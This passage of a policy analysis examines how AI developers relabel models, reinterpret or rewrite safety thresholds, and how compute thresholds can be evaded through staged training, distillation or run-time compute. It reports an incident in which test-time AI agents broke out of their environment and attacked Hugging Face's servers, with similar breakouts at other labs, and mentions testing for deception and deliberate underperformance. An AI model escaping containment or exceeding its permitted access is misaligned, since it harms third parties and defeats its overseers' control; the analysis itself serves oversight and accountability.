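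An AI company's testers might likewise give a model the benefit of the doubt because they know how hard their colleagues have worked on it. A bonus scheme that ignored test results would not remove that sympathy. New York ended the problem by having the exams graded by people who had the same training as the earlier graders but did not know the students.

The extra marks also harmed some of the students they were meant to help. A raised score made students 16.7 percentage points more likely to graduate, but 9.8 points less likely to meet the requirements for a more advanced diploma. Dee and colleagues think some students moved on without learning the basic material. A company that underrates its own model can likewise harm itself, as OpenAI did before the attack on Hugging Face.

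### Auditors chosen and paid by the plants they audit

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many industrial plants to have private auditors measure their pollution. Each plant traditionally chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial of a different arrangement. In the treatment group, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

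Under the old system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Auditors in the treatment group were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the limit. The plants then cut their actual pollution, which the rule was meant to control, by 0.21 standard deviations. If pollution levels were normally distributed, that would move a plant from the median to about the 42nd percentile. This improvement was much smaller than the change in reporting.

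The trial changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked all at once, so it does not show how much each change contributed. A government that copied only the central fund might get less honest readings than Gujarat did.

AI developers often select their outside testers and, as METR's work with OpenAI and Anthropic showed, control what those testers can publish. The conflict of interest is therefore similar even if the tester is a non-profit and takes no fee. Assigning testers at random would be harder, because few organisations have the staff and security to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities. With only two qualified testers, a developer can still work out who is likely to test its next model.

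Repeating a measurement is also harder with AI than it was in Gujarat, where an engineer could return to the same chimney with the same equipment. An AI tester needs access to the model without its safeguards and must put as much effort into eliciting its capabilities as the first team did. Otherwise, two honest teams could get different results, so an inspector who found a discrepancy would have to rule out differences in prompts or tools before accusing anyone of false reporting.

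### How AI tests compare

| | New York exams | Gujarat audits | AI capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided the result | Teachers at the student's school | Auditors chosen and paid by the plant | Usually the developer, sometimes with outside testers |
| Result they had reason to prefer | A pass | A reading below the legal limit | A score below the threshold, if crossing is expensive |
| Number of results | Exams from about 1.1 million students | Readings from several hundred plants | A few major models a year from each developer |
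| Stability of the measure | The same scale from 0 to 100 for years | Fixed legal limits in physical units | Testers replace tests as models outgrow them |
| What reduced false results | An end to one-sided re-scoring, then grading by strangers | Random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements | No comparable reform with measured results |

Dee and colleagues had so many scores that they could detect manipulation from the scores alone. AI tests produce too few results near any threshold for that method to work, just as there are too few models near a compute threshold to measure bunching.

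Waiting for more results might not help, because there may be no stable earlier period to compare with a later reform. New York's cutoffs still meant much the same after several years, but an AI test from two years ago may be too easy for every new model. Companies also use different tests and change their definitions, so a shift in scores could reflect a new test, a better model or a more generous grader.

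Repeating the measurement avoids most of this difficulty. An inspector in Gujarat could expose a false reading at one plant without knowing the readings from hundreds of others. Likewise, an outside team with full access could repeat a developer's test on one model and compare the two results.

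## Relabelling models and rewriting thresholds at AI companies

An outside team can repeat a developer's test only if the developer accepts that the model needed testing. A developer can instead say its rules do not cover the model, interpret them as requiring less, or change them. All three have led to disputes since 2025 over models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The public evidence is mostly published rules, dates and company statements, which seldom show why a company acted as it did.

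### Models released without a safety report

OpenAI usually publishes a system card, a report on a model's safety testing, when it releases a major model, but it released GPT-4.1 without one in April 2025. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025), a spokesperson said that GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model" and would not get a separate card. *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT* reported the following month that researchers had accused the company of lowering its transparency standards. OpenAI replied that the model, although better and faster than GPT-4o, introduced no new modalities (kinds of input or output) or ways of interacting with it.

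The day after the release, OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework. The framework covers "every frontier model" that the company plans to release and gives o1 and o3 as examples, but does not define the term. Its more general test is whether a release has a "plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold whose risks the company has not already addressed. OpenAI had a reasonable case that this release did not meet that test, because it had concluded that even its most advanced models were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks, so a weaker model was unlikely to pose them.

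OpenAI's case for not publishing a system card was weaker. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced version 2, OpenAI promised to keep publishing its findings "with each frontier model release" and listed GPT-4o among the models for which it had done so. It then released GPT-4.1, which was better than GPT-4o, without a card. The two decisions are consistent only if "frontier" means close to the company's best model at the time. On that reading, a developer can release a model without a report because it already has a stronger model, even if the new model would have needed a report a year earlier.

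Some safety results appeared in May, when OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT. VentureBeat reported that the model scored 0.96 at resisting human-written jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training) but 0.23 on an academic jailbreak test called StrongReject, lower than GPT-4o-mini and o3. These scores measure resistance to misuse and provide little evidence of the abilities that capability thresholds cover.

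OpenAI therefore departed from its usual practice and justified this with the term "frontier model", which it had not defined, but nothing published shows that GPT-4.1 was dangerous or that the company broke its framework. Under Version 2 of the framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision on whether the framework covers a model in ambiguous cases. A dated decision by that group would support OpenAI's account, but the spokesperson did not mention one. California's SB 53 has since made this argument harder to make, because it defines a frontier model by its training compute.

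Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 under a different label, "experimental", and did not publish the model card until April. A lighter rule for experiments makes sense when a developer gives a model to a few testers to find its faults, but less sense when the public can use the model, because the label does not reduce the number of people who could misuse it. The release dates do not show whether Google had finished its safety tests before the release. To judge the label, an outsider would need to know when those tests took place and how many people had access before the card appeared.

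### When the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex applied

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the coding model it had rated High for cybersecurity as a precaution. The group claimed that OpenAI lacked the safeguards that a High rating required against misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so the alleged breach could also have broken state law. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) described the case as a possible first test of the statute.

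OpenAI replied that these safeguards apply only if a model is also capable of "long-range autonomy". The framework defines this as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough for something like a cyberattack.

| Passage | Content | Reading it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards required at High for cybersecurity | Safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", with no mention of autonomy | The Midas Project's |
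| Description of the risk at High | Models that could bypass OpenAI's containment are a danger "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy | OpenAI's |
| Entry on long-range autonomy | A misalignment safeguards report for any model rated High or Critical in any tracked category | The Midas Project's |
| Arguments that can support such safeguards | One is "Lack of Autonomous Capability" | Partly both |

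The last passage may reconcile the others. If a model cannot act alone for long, OpenAI can argue that the risk from misalignment is low, but it would still have to write a safeguards report and make the argument there. OpenAI said publicly that the safeguards were not required, not that it had met the requirement in this way.

OpenAI also called its wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card. It published that card alongside the model, whose release depended on the clarification. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have resolved any ambiguity beforehand. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the criteria did not look ambiguous to him.

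Even on OpenAI's reading, the company had to establish that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It said that the model "did not demonstrate" this ability in proxy tests and that internal experts agreed, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure the ability. The results in OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) are mixed. The model completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with eight for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. In one scenario, it had to keep control of a remote machine over an unreliable connection, which took long stretches of trial and error. OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".

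However, the simulated networks had no defenders to notice and respond to an attack. In a separate test by the security company Irregular, the model also solved none of the challenges, which required it to plan and carry out attacks in several stages. The model's autonomy may have improved without meeting the framework's definition, so these results do not refute OpenAI's claim, but they make it hard to consider the matter settled.

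OpenAI applied different burdens of proof to the same model's hacking ability and autonomy. It rated the model High for hacking because it could not rule the ability out, but withheld safeguards for autonomy because the model had not demonstrated the ability. If it had treated autonomy as it treated hacking, the weakness of its proxy tests would have been a reason to add the safeguards. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested the model for deception and sabotage, warned in the model's system card that its findings might reduce confidence in safety arguments based mainly on what a model cannot do.

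The precautionary rating also complicates the criticism. If rating a model High as a precaution exposes a developer to legal claims over every safeguard tied to that rating, the developer has a reason to wait for proof before rating another model High. But the public learns little from a High rating if the developer can choose afterwards which of the High safeguards apply.

### What became of the complaint

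The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex has no known resolution. The Attorney General's office told Nolan in February that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Its later public actions concerned the attack on Hugging Face. It announced a formal investigation of that attack in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI around the start of October, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

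On 16 November the Attorney General sued OpenAI. The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. The complaint could still rely on SB 53, because the unfair competition law covers business practices that break other laws. The opening paragraphs accuse OpenAI of knowingly developing dangerous models without enough safeguards or monitoring, and of assuring the public that it tested them under strict control.

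Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that California wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the conduct. OpenAI responded that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. A finding against OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack would not by itself show that the Midas Project had read the framework correctly in February.

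The attack may also have fallen outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cited a Politico report that it did, and that OpenAI had revealed the attack voluntarily.

### Whether the models that attacked Hugging Face were Critical

The attack revived the argument about autonomy and started another about whether the models involved had reached Critical, OpenAI's highest rating, for cybersecurity. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, quoted several critics who thought they had. If a model reaches that level, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards adequate for Critical. In July, OpenAI did not say directly whether the models had reached it, but said it would publish a report after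 a review.

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought the models were at Critical on a plain reading, but acknowledged that the wording left room for dispute. One part of the definition refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and the attack may not have involved the most severe kinds, such as those that give an intruder control of a computer's operating system.

The critics have a better argument under the other part of the definition, which covers new strategies for attacking "hardened targets" given only a general goal. That part does not mention severity. The agents had the goal of solving a test, and they found their own way to another company's servers. OpenAI could still have answered that Hugging Face was not a hardened target or that the methods were not new, because the framework defines neither term.

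OpenAI never publicly rated the July models Critical, and in September it called GPT-6 Astra the first model it had designated at that level. By then the company had paused part of its training and strengthened its controls, which was much of what a Critical rating would have required. But it did not say whether the July models had crossed the threshold. That left unresolved whether OpenAI should have stopped development earlier, when it had a model with those abilities and was not monitoring its tests.

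OpenAI's February defence about autonomy became outdated when the later models worked without human direction for days. Johnston asked where the safeguards against misalignment were now. But the attack did not prove his case about GPT-5.3-Codex, because the main model involved was one that OpenAI developed later.

### Removing persuasion from the tracked risks

Besides disputing a rule's wording, a company can change the rule. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework and removed persuasion from the risks for which it sets capability thresholds. Under the 2023 version, a model would have been rated Critical if it could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief contrary to their interests.

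Version 2 introduced five criteria for a tracked risk: it must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (existing tools could not already cause the same harm), and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It wrote that persuasion did not fit the criteria and that many of the problems it posed required society-wide solutions. OpenAI said it would continue to handle the risk through its usage rules, such as limits on political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

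OpenAI did not say which criterion persuasion failed, so the decision is hard to check. If AI-written propaganda caused $300 billion in damage over ten years, the harm would be severe, but it might fail the last criterion because it was gradual and governments had time to respond. A reader could accept that reasoning and still think a risk of this size deserved a threshold. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, published on thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz found OpenAI's argument unpersuasive. He agreed that persuasion needed a wider response but did not think this relieved the company of responsibility.

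The timing partly supports each side. In February 2025, two months before the change, OpenAI (2025) announced that it was working on a revision with refined risk thresholds, so it did not start the revision to clear one model for release. But The Decoder noted that the revision came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews. The company's head of preparedness said that automation had helped it strike "a good balance".

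The same revision made other parts of the framework stricter. OpenAI made AI self-improvement a separate tracked category and began studying whether models might deliberately underperform in tests. It also set conditions for weakening its safeguards in response to a competitor's release of a dangerous model. OpenAI must confirm the release, publicly acknowledge the change, judge that overall risk will not rise meaningfully, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Few companies have promised to explain a future relaxation in this much detail. However, the revision also removed the persuasion category.

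In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document on its legal duties, which it said covered "harmful manipulation", a risk close to persuasion. OpenAI can therefore assess manipulation to comply with the law even though its own framework has no persuasion threshold.

That separate document may also affect disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that the company's Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond legal requirements and may define catastrophic risk differently. If a court accepted the new document as the framework that SB 53 requires, some promises in the Preparedness Framework might become voluntary again. OpenAI published the new document about three months after the Midas Project's complaint, but it had an ordinary reason to publish one, since California and the European Union require specific content.

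### Anthropic's changes to its security standard and pause pledge

Anthropic changed its rule much closer to a release. In May 2025, shortly before it launched Claude Opus 4, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to no longer require protecting the model's weights against sophisticated insiders. Opus 4 was the first model Anthropic released under ASL-3. If the company could not have met the older standard in time, the change would have let it release the model on schedule without breaking its commitment.

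The narrower standard could have had a technical justification. Anthropic designed ASL-3 mainly to stop people with limited resources from getting help with known weapons, and highly skilled insiders are rarer and harder to stop. The company also kept some protection against insiders, including two-person authorisation. But Anthropic could have reasoned the same way when it wrote the original standard, so an outsider would want to know what it had learned since. The timing of the change justifies suspicion but does not prove the motive. An internal security assessment from before the change could show whether Anthropic was about to miss the original standard.

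Anthropic gave fuller reasons for version 3.0 of its policy, published on 24 February 2026, which ended its pledge to pause if safeguards were not ready. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, the company cited the speed of AI development and the lack of a federal consensus on regulation. Semafor reported that an executive saw no sense in making commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", and that a board member preferred flexible responses over "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

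These reasons are more about the disadvantages of keeping the promise than about the danger of the models. They can still be good reasons. A pause by one company may protect nobody if others continue, and Anthropic had hoped in 2023 that its policy would lead to industry standards or laws that bound everyone. But if the danger had not fallen, the argument for the old threshold was as strong as before, and Anthropic had decided that it could no longer act on it alone. Anthropic openly declared this change of policy, and presenting it as a scientific correction would be misleading.

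Version 3.0 also committed Anthropic to publishing a roadmap of its planned safety measures and submitting its risk reports to outside reviewers who know the field and have no major conflicts of interest. These additions make the company's decisions easier to examine, but the policy no longer requires a pause, so a reviewer who finds a danger cannot enforce one.

In the same version, Anthropic dropped the undecided cyber category. This removed no existing duty, but it meant the company gave up on setting a threshold. Five months later, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and The Next Web reported that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days. Anthropic could not have known in February that these incidents would happen, but they show that being undecided was a poor reason to drop the category, because the risk was growing while the company had no threshold.

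On the day Anthropic published version 3.0, the US defence secretary gave the company until the end of the week to relax its limits on military use of its models. The timing alone does not show that the two events were linked. The military dispute concerned what customers could do with existing models, and the sources do not connect it to the pause pledge.

### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. According to Constantin, the company said that the document, most of which dated from December 2023, no longer suited the systems it was building. The attack on Hugging Face and the early evidence about Astra had exposed gaps in the framework, which had concentrated on a model's release, while the attack happened during a test.

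In the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. Instead, it designated Astra as Critical under the existing definition, two weeks after announcing the rewrite. This order helped outsiders interpret the decision. If OpenAI had first published a new definition of Critical and then placed Astra below it, they could not easily have told whether the result was due to the model's capabilities or the new definition.

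By early December OpenAI had published several related documents but, as far as is publicly known, no new version of the framework. The most detailed, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), appeared on 18 November. The company now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. It trains frontier models without live internet access, has begun to use safety cases, and monitors all internal uses that involve tools. These practices are stricter than the 2025 text in several respects.

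In the November post, OpenAI writes that its decisions at each stage "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, whereas the 2025 framework has the group review every capability report. The post does not replace the framework, so the looser wording may just be imprecise drafting. But until OpenAI publishes the new version, outsiders cannot tell which of the practices are permanent rules and which the company can drop without announcing a revision.

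OpenAI's proposal for shared industry limits allows for the limits to change as confidence in safety techniques grows, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The companies would still need to settle who decides when confidence has grown enough.

### Stricter treatment before a rule required it

Companies have also chosen the more burdensome interpretation, as when they gave Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex precautionary ratings. OpenAI later held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. According to InfoCom, Anthropic delayed pre-training of new advanced models by six weeks and said the decision did not depend on any security incident.

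These decisions are strong evidence that developers do not always relabel their models to avoid safeguards. Holding back a model reduces sales, and a company that cared only about the formal rating could have kept testing until it found a reason for a lower one.

These cases are weaker evidence about what a company does when a safeguard is not ready. OpenAI had spent months preparing its protections against malicious users before it rated GPT-5.3-Codex High, so accepting the duties that came with that rating did not delay the release. The dispute was over safeguards that OpenAI said it did not need. Anthropic adopted ASL-3 early, but it narrowed the security standard first. Both cases are consistent with a company being cautious where it could readily meet the requirements, though they could also have resulted from separate decisions by different teams.

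### Why thresholds written in 2023 had to change

A company that never revised its first thresholds would also have served the public badly. OpenAI (2023) called its original framework a "living document" that would change as the company learned more. At the time, nobody had tested a model that could work for hours as an agent or break into another company's network.

Some of the changes clearly came from experience and fixed weaknesses in the old text. OpenAI dropped its "low" and "medium" levels in 2025 because they had not affected any decisions. It separated self-improvement from autonomous replication, a model's ability to survive and spread on its own, because the two required different tests. New reasoning methods also let the company improve models without a major training run, so it needed automated tests it could run more often.

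| Date | Company | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Removed persuasion, moved nuclear risk to a research category, and tracked self-improvement separately | Mixed |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Excluded sophisticated insiders from ASL-3 security | Looser |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Dropped the pause pledge and the cyber category; added a roadmap and outside review | Looser on stopping, stricter on disclosure |
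| April 2026 | Google DeepMind | Added a lower, tracked level for biological and similar weapons | Stricter |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Announced a rewrite and more monitoring | Stricter in practice; new text not yet published |

Safety policies need revision, but that does not justify every change. A developer may change its policy because it has learned that a test is too easy or that a safeguard is too expensive, and the new wording may be the same in either case. As Johnston told Nolan, SB 53 already allows a company to change its safety plan as needed, provided that it does not violate the plan or lie about it. Under the law, it therefore matters whether a company changes a rule before or after it relies on the new meaning.

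### A checklist for revisions

Someone assessing a revision should compare what the old and new texts would each require of the company for its next model. If the requirements are the same, the revision is unlikely to be an attempt to avoid a duty. If the new text requires less, the four checks below help judge whether the company had a good reason. A bad result on one check is a reason to ask for more evidence, while bad results on all four would be hard to explain unless the company was trying to avoid a duty.

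| Check | Suggests a justified revision | Suggests a convenient revision | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | The company announces the change well before a model depends on it | The change appears with, or just before, a release that the old text could have delayed | OpenAI gave two months' notice of its 2025 revision but clarified the autonomy condition on the day it released GPT-5.3-Codex |
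| Stated evidence | The company cites test results or a threat analysis that others can examine | It cites only cost or competition, or says the old words always meant something else | Anthropic justified dropping its pause pledge mainly by the behaviour of competitors and governments |
| Direction of change | Some duties become stricter, or a new safeguard gives the same protection as the old one | The only duty to disappear is one that the next model would have triggered | Anthropic narrowed its security standard just before the first release that had to meet it |
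| Outside review | Independent reviewers see both texts and the test results before the change takes effect | The company alone decides and publishes only the new text | Anthropic's 2026 policy provides for outside review of risk reports, which is not the same as review of changes to the policy |

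## Dividing, reusing and relocating AI development below a compute threshold

A compute threshold leaves less room for argument than an undefined term such as "frontier model", but lawmakers still have to decide which operations count toward it. Some of the work that makes a model capable can fall outside the count. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) examined several techniques that maintain or improve a model's abilities while using less of the compute that laws count.

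The table compares the European Commission's guidelines with the counting provision in California's SB 53.

| Computation | Commission's guidelines | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Later training by the same developer | Counted | Counted |
| Training behind weights taken from an existing model | Counted | Counts the original run, but does not say whether this includes another company's run |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counted, including discarded data | Not mentioned |
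| Generating public synthetic data | Need not count | Not mentioned |
| Training the larger model used in distillation | Need not count | Not mentioned |
| Training reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning | Need not count | Not mentioned |
| Running the finished model for users | Not counted | Not counted |

The guidelines do not bind providers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it can revise the list of exclusions without amending the Act, whereas California would have to amend its statute to make a similar change.

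### Training in stages

Suppose a developer trains a model in three stages of 4 × 10^24 FLOP each. Every stage is below the EU's threshold of 10^25, but together they come to 1.2 × 10^25.

Earlier American rules might have missed such a model. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, President Biden's executive order did not say whether fine-tuning counted toward its compute threshold. California's vetoed SB 1047 seems to have counted it only if the starting model was already above the threshold.

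The Commission closes this gap by treating everything a provider does after the start of the main training run as work on the same model, including work after release and work that others do on the provider's behalf. The total in the example is therefore 1.2 × 10^25. California's SB 53 would also add up the stages, but its threshold is ten times the EU's. An honest developer can add up the stages with little effort because it already has records of its own training.

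### Modifying another company's model

The Commission applies its one-third test when a different company does the later work. If three companies each carried out one stage of the example, the second would add as much compute as had gone into the model it received, and the third would add half as much, so both would become providers. Since the Commission also counts the compute behind inherited weights, the third company's model would total 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

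Smaller additions can fall outside the test. If a company uses 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to improve another company's model, which was trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the total is 1.15 × 10^25, but the modification uses 28% of the original compute. The modifying company would not normally become a provider, and the original provider need not count work that it neither did nor commissioned. If three unrelated companies each added 30% to the compute of the model they received, the last model would have about 2.2 times the original compute.

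According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a company that does become a provider usually has to document only its own changes and data. But if the original model has systemic risk, the company takes on all the duties for such models, including notifying the Commission, so crossing the one-third line brings a separate jump in obligations.

The share of compute can also be a poor guide to how much a modification matters. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, makes this point in a critique written with contributors from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter. It estimates that the reasoning training for OpenAI's o1 probably used less than 10% of the compute for GPT-4o's pre-training. On GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions, o1 scored 77% and GPT-4o 48%. OpenAI has not confirmed that it built o1 on GPT-4o, and some of the gain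 came from letting o1 reason for longer at run time. Still, if another company had made this improvement to GPT-4o, the compute it used would have been well below the one-third threshold.

The test leaves the Commission some discretion. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes it as a general presumption and says the significance of a change is judged case by case. The Commission might therefore act if it learned of a small modification that greatly improved a model.

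Pistillo and Villalobos proposed a lower figure for the United States, under which fine-tuning would count once it exceeded 15% of the original compute. They derived this from an earlier study of how prediction error falls as compute grows. Errors in that study varied by about 1% by chance, so they looked for an improvement of 2%, which required 14.4% more compute:

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

This shows how much ordinary training it takes to produce a detectable improvement, but reasoning training can produce a much larger improvement with less compute. The o1 estimate would also be below 15%. The exemption makes sense for the tens of thousands of modified models people share online, which no regulator could track, but less sense for a developer's own fine-tuning, which the EU and California already count in full.

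### Distillation and synthetic data

In distillation, the larger model is called the teacher and the smaller one the student. Suppose a developer trains a student with 5 × 10^24 FLOP on data from a teacher. Generating the data took 10^24 FLOP, and training the teacher took 3 × 10^25.

| What the rule counts | Total (FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| The student's training | 5 × 10^24 | No |
| The student's training and the data | 6 × 10^24 | No |
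| Both of these and the teacher's training | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes |

Under the Commission's guidelines, the compute total is 6 × 10^24 FLOP if the data is private and 5 × 10^24 if it is public. The student's own training is the only compute that SB 53 clearly counts. A court might decide that generating the data was part of training the model, but the statute does not explicitly include it.

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and similar techniques can cut the compute needed for a given ability by up to a factor of ten. In one experiment they cite, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. Both results come from models far smaller than today's leading ones, so the reduction near a legal threshold is uncertain.

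Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would count the training of a teacher model, meaning one that another model learns from, if the same developer paid for it. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose reported direct development cost of less than $6 million left out the cost of DeepSeek-R1, the more powerful model it had learned from.

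Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, prefer a narrower count. They would count computation only if it directly updates the final model's parameters or produces training material that depends on the model's current state. This excludes the compute used earlier to train a teacher model. They also argue that nobody can reliably measure how much of the compute behind one model contributes to the abilities of another.

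The part of the test that covers training material matters for systems that learn from their own output. AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while learning from it took 10^11. A rule that counted only parameter updates would have missed more than 99% of the compute.

Erben and colleagues would not count the compute used to generate synthetic data that any developer could reuse, because such data resembles a dataset written by people. But they acknowledge that the AI Act's recitals list synthetic data generation among the activities to count. Epoch AI reports that generating synthetic data took about a quarter of the pre-training compute budget for Microsoft's phi-4.

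Counting the teacher's compute can greatly overstate what a small student can do. If the teacher in the example were also used to train a student with 2 × 10^23 FLOP, perhaps for use on a phone, the student's total would be 3.02 × 10^25 FLOP, although it might be far weaker than the teacher. Leaving out the teacher's compute understates the student's capabilities when it is nearly as good as the teacher.

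Pistillo and Villalobos suggest two other rules. One would cover every student model whose teacher model was above the threshold, which would include the phone model. The other would lower the threshold tenfold for distilled models, to 10^24 FLOP in the EU. That would cover the student in the table, but it would also cover a student distilled from a weak teacher.

Overcounting compute is easier to correct in the EU, where a provider can argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities. California has no such procedure, so a rule there that counted a teacher model's compute toward its student model's total would need an exception for weak student models.

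A developer might also train a teacher model above the threshold, keep it for internal use and sell only the student. The EU's duties fall on companies that place a model on the market, and the Act's definition excludes models used for research before release, so the teacher might not be covered. Under SB 53, training the teacher would make the company a frontier developer even if it sold only the student, though the student itself would not count as a frontier model.

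The exclusion for public synthetic data leaves a smaller gap. The Commission reasons that such data may be indistinguishable from other public data. That is true of data a developer finds online, but a developer that generated and published the data itself knows where it came from. Casper and colleagues suggest requiring a developer to count any open resources that it released itself recently, for instance in the six months before it began work on the model.

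### Merged models, discarded versions and safety work

Developers can also combine several trained models, for example by merging their weights into a single set. The Commission counts the compute used to train all the merged weights. Erben and colleagues would also add up this compute, counting any shared starting model only once, though they note that merging adds less ability than the total suggests.

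Erben and colleagues disagree with the Commission about how to count compute for mixture-of-experts models, which contain several specialised parts and use only some of them at a time. If a developer builds one from ten existing models of 10^25 FLOP each, the Commission's rule adds them up to 10^26. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest single model, 10^25, because the combination mainly draws on abilities that its parts already have. They concede that a developer could hide compute this way, and say regulators may need to reconsider if that happens. The Commission's rule prevents this but may overstate what the combined model can do.

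Another technique uses a small trained model as the starting point for a larger one. Pistillo and Villalobos report that this saves 20% to 76% of compute, and they propose lowering the threshold for such models to as little as a fifth of its usual level. The Commission already counts the compute used to train the small model but does not adjust for the saving. An adjustment would be hard to maintain, because developers keep finding new ways to save compute and each would need its own figure.

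The proposals also differ on versions that a developer trains and then discards. Casper and colleagues would count them, since training several versions and keeping the best is part of producing a good model. Erben and colleagues would leave them out because they do not contribute to the final model's parameters. A rule that counts them is harder to manipulate but requires deciding which experiments belonged to which model.

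A developer just below a compute threshold has some reason to skip safety training, because that training can push the model over it. If a model has used 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, another 2 × 10^23 used to teach it to refuse criminal requests would take it past the EU threshold. The Commission exempts purely diagnostic work, such as testing, but its general rule counts any training that changes the parameters. Casper and colleagues would exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, if the developer can justify the exemption to an auditor. Erben and colleagues oppose such exemptions because safety techniques can also improve a model's abilities.

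### Extra computation at run time

A developer can also train a smaller model and use more compute to answer each request. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute per request can replace about a 100-fold increase in training compute. For mathematics and coding, extra compute per request can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase, but only at 100,000 to 1 million times the usual amount.

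One proposal is to convert the extra run-time compute into an equivalent amount of training compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP would normally use about 10^11 FLOP per request. If it used 10^14 instead, the conversion would treat it as a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU threshold.

Pistillo and Villalobos call this equivalence illustrative, and it varies between tasks. The rule would also require regulators to watch many more models, because a model trained with 10^22 FLOP could in principle qualify. Cost limits the problem when a company serves millions of people, since the company pays for the extra compute on every request, but it is less of a limit for an attacker who needs only one good answer.

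Tools can also make a model more capable without further training. Epoch AI gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Code, which makes the underlying model a much better programmer by giving it access to software and databases. No method of counting training compute can measure this improvement, so a regulator would have to test the complete system.

### Affiliates, cloud providers and countries

Splitting work between companies or data centres doesn't change the amount of computation, but it may change the legal total, depending on how the law defines the developer. Casper and colleagues define the developer to include every legal entity in a formal partnership to build the model. The Commission's rule on work done "on behalf of the provider" similarly covers work by a subsidiary or contractor. SB 53's affiliates rule covers only revenue, which could lead to a dispute if one affiliate trained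 a model and another fine-tuned it.

A developer that uses several cloud providers must still add up the compute from all of them, but spreading the work can make a false total harder to detect. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) call splitting or disguising work to avoid regulation "compute structuring", by analogy with splitting cash deposits.

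They conclude that regulators could probably detect evasion if cloud companies identified their customers and shared reports of large jobs. They assume that fewer than ten cloud companies can host the largest training runs. They expect evasion to remain possible but to lengthen a typical project from about 100 days to three years or more, by which time other models would have overtaken the one being trained.

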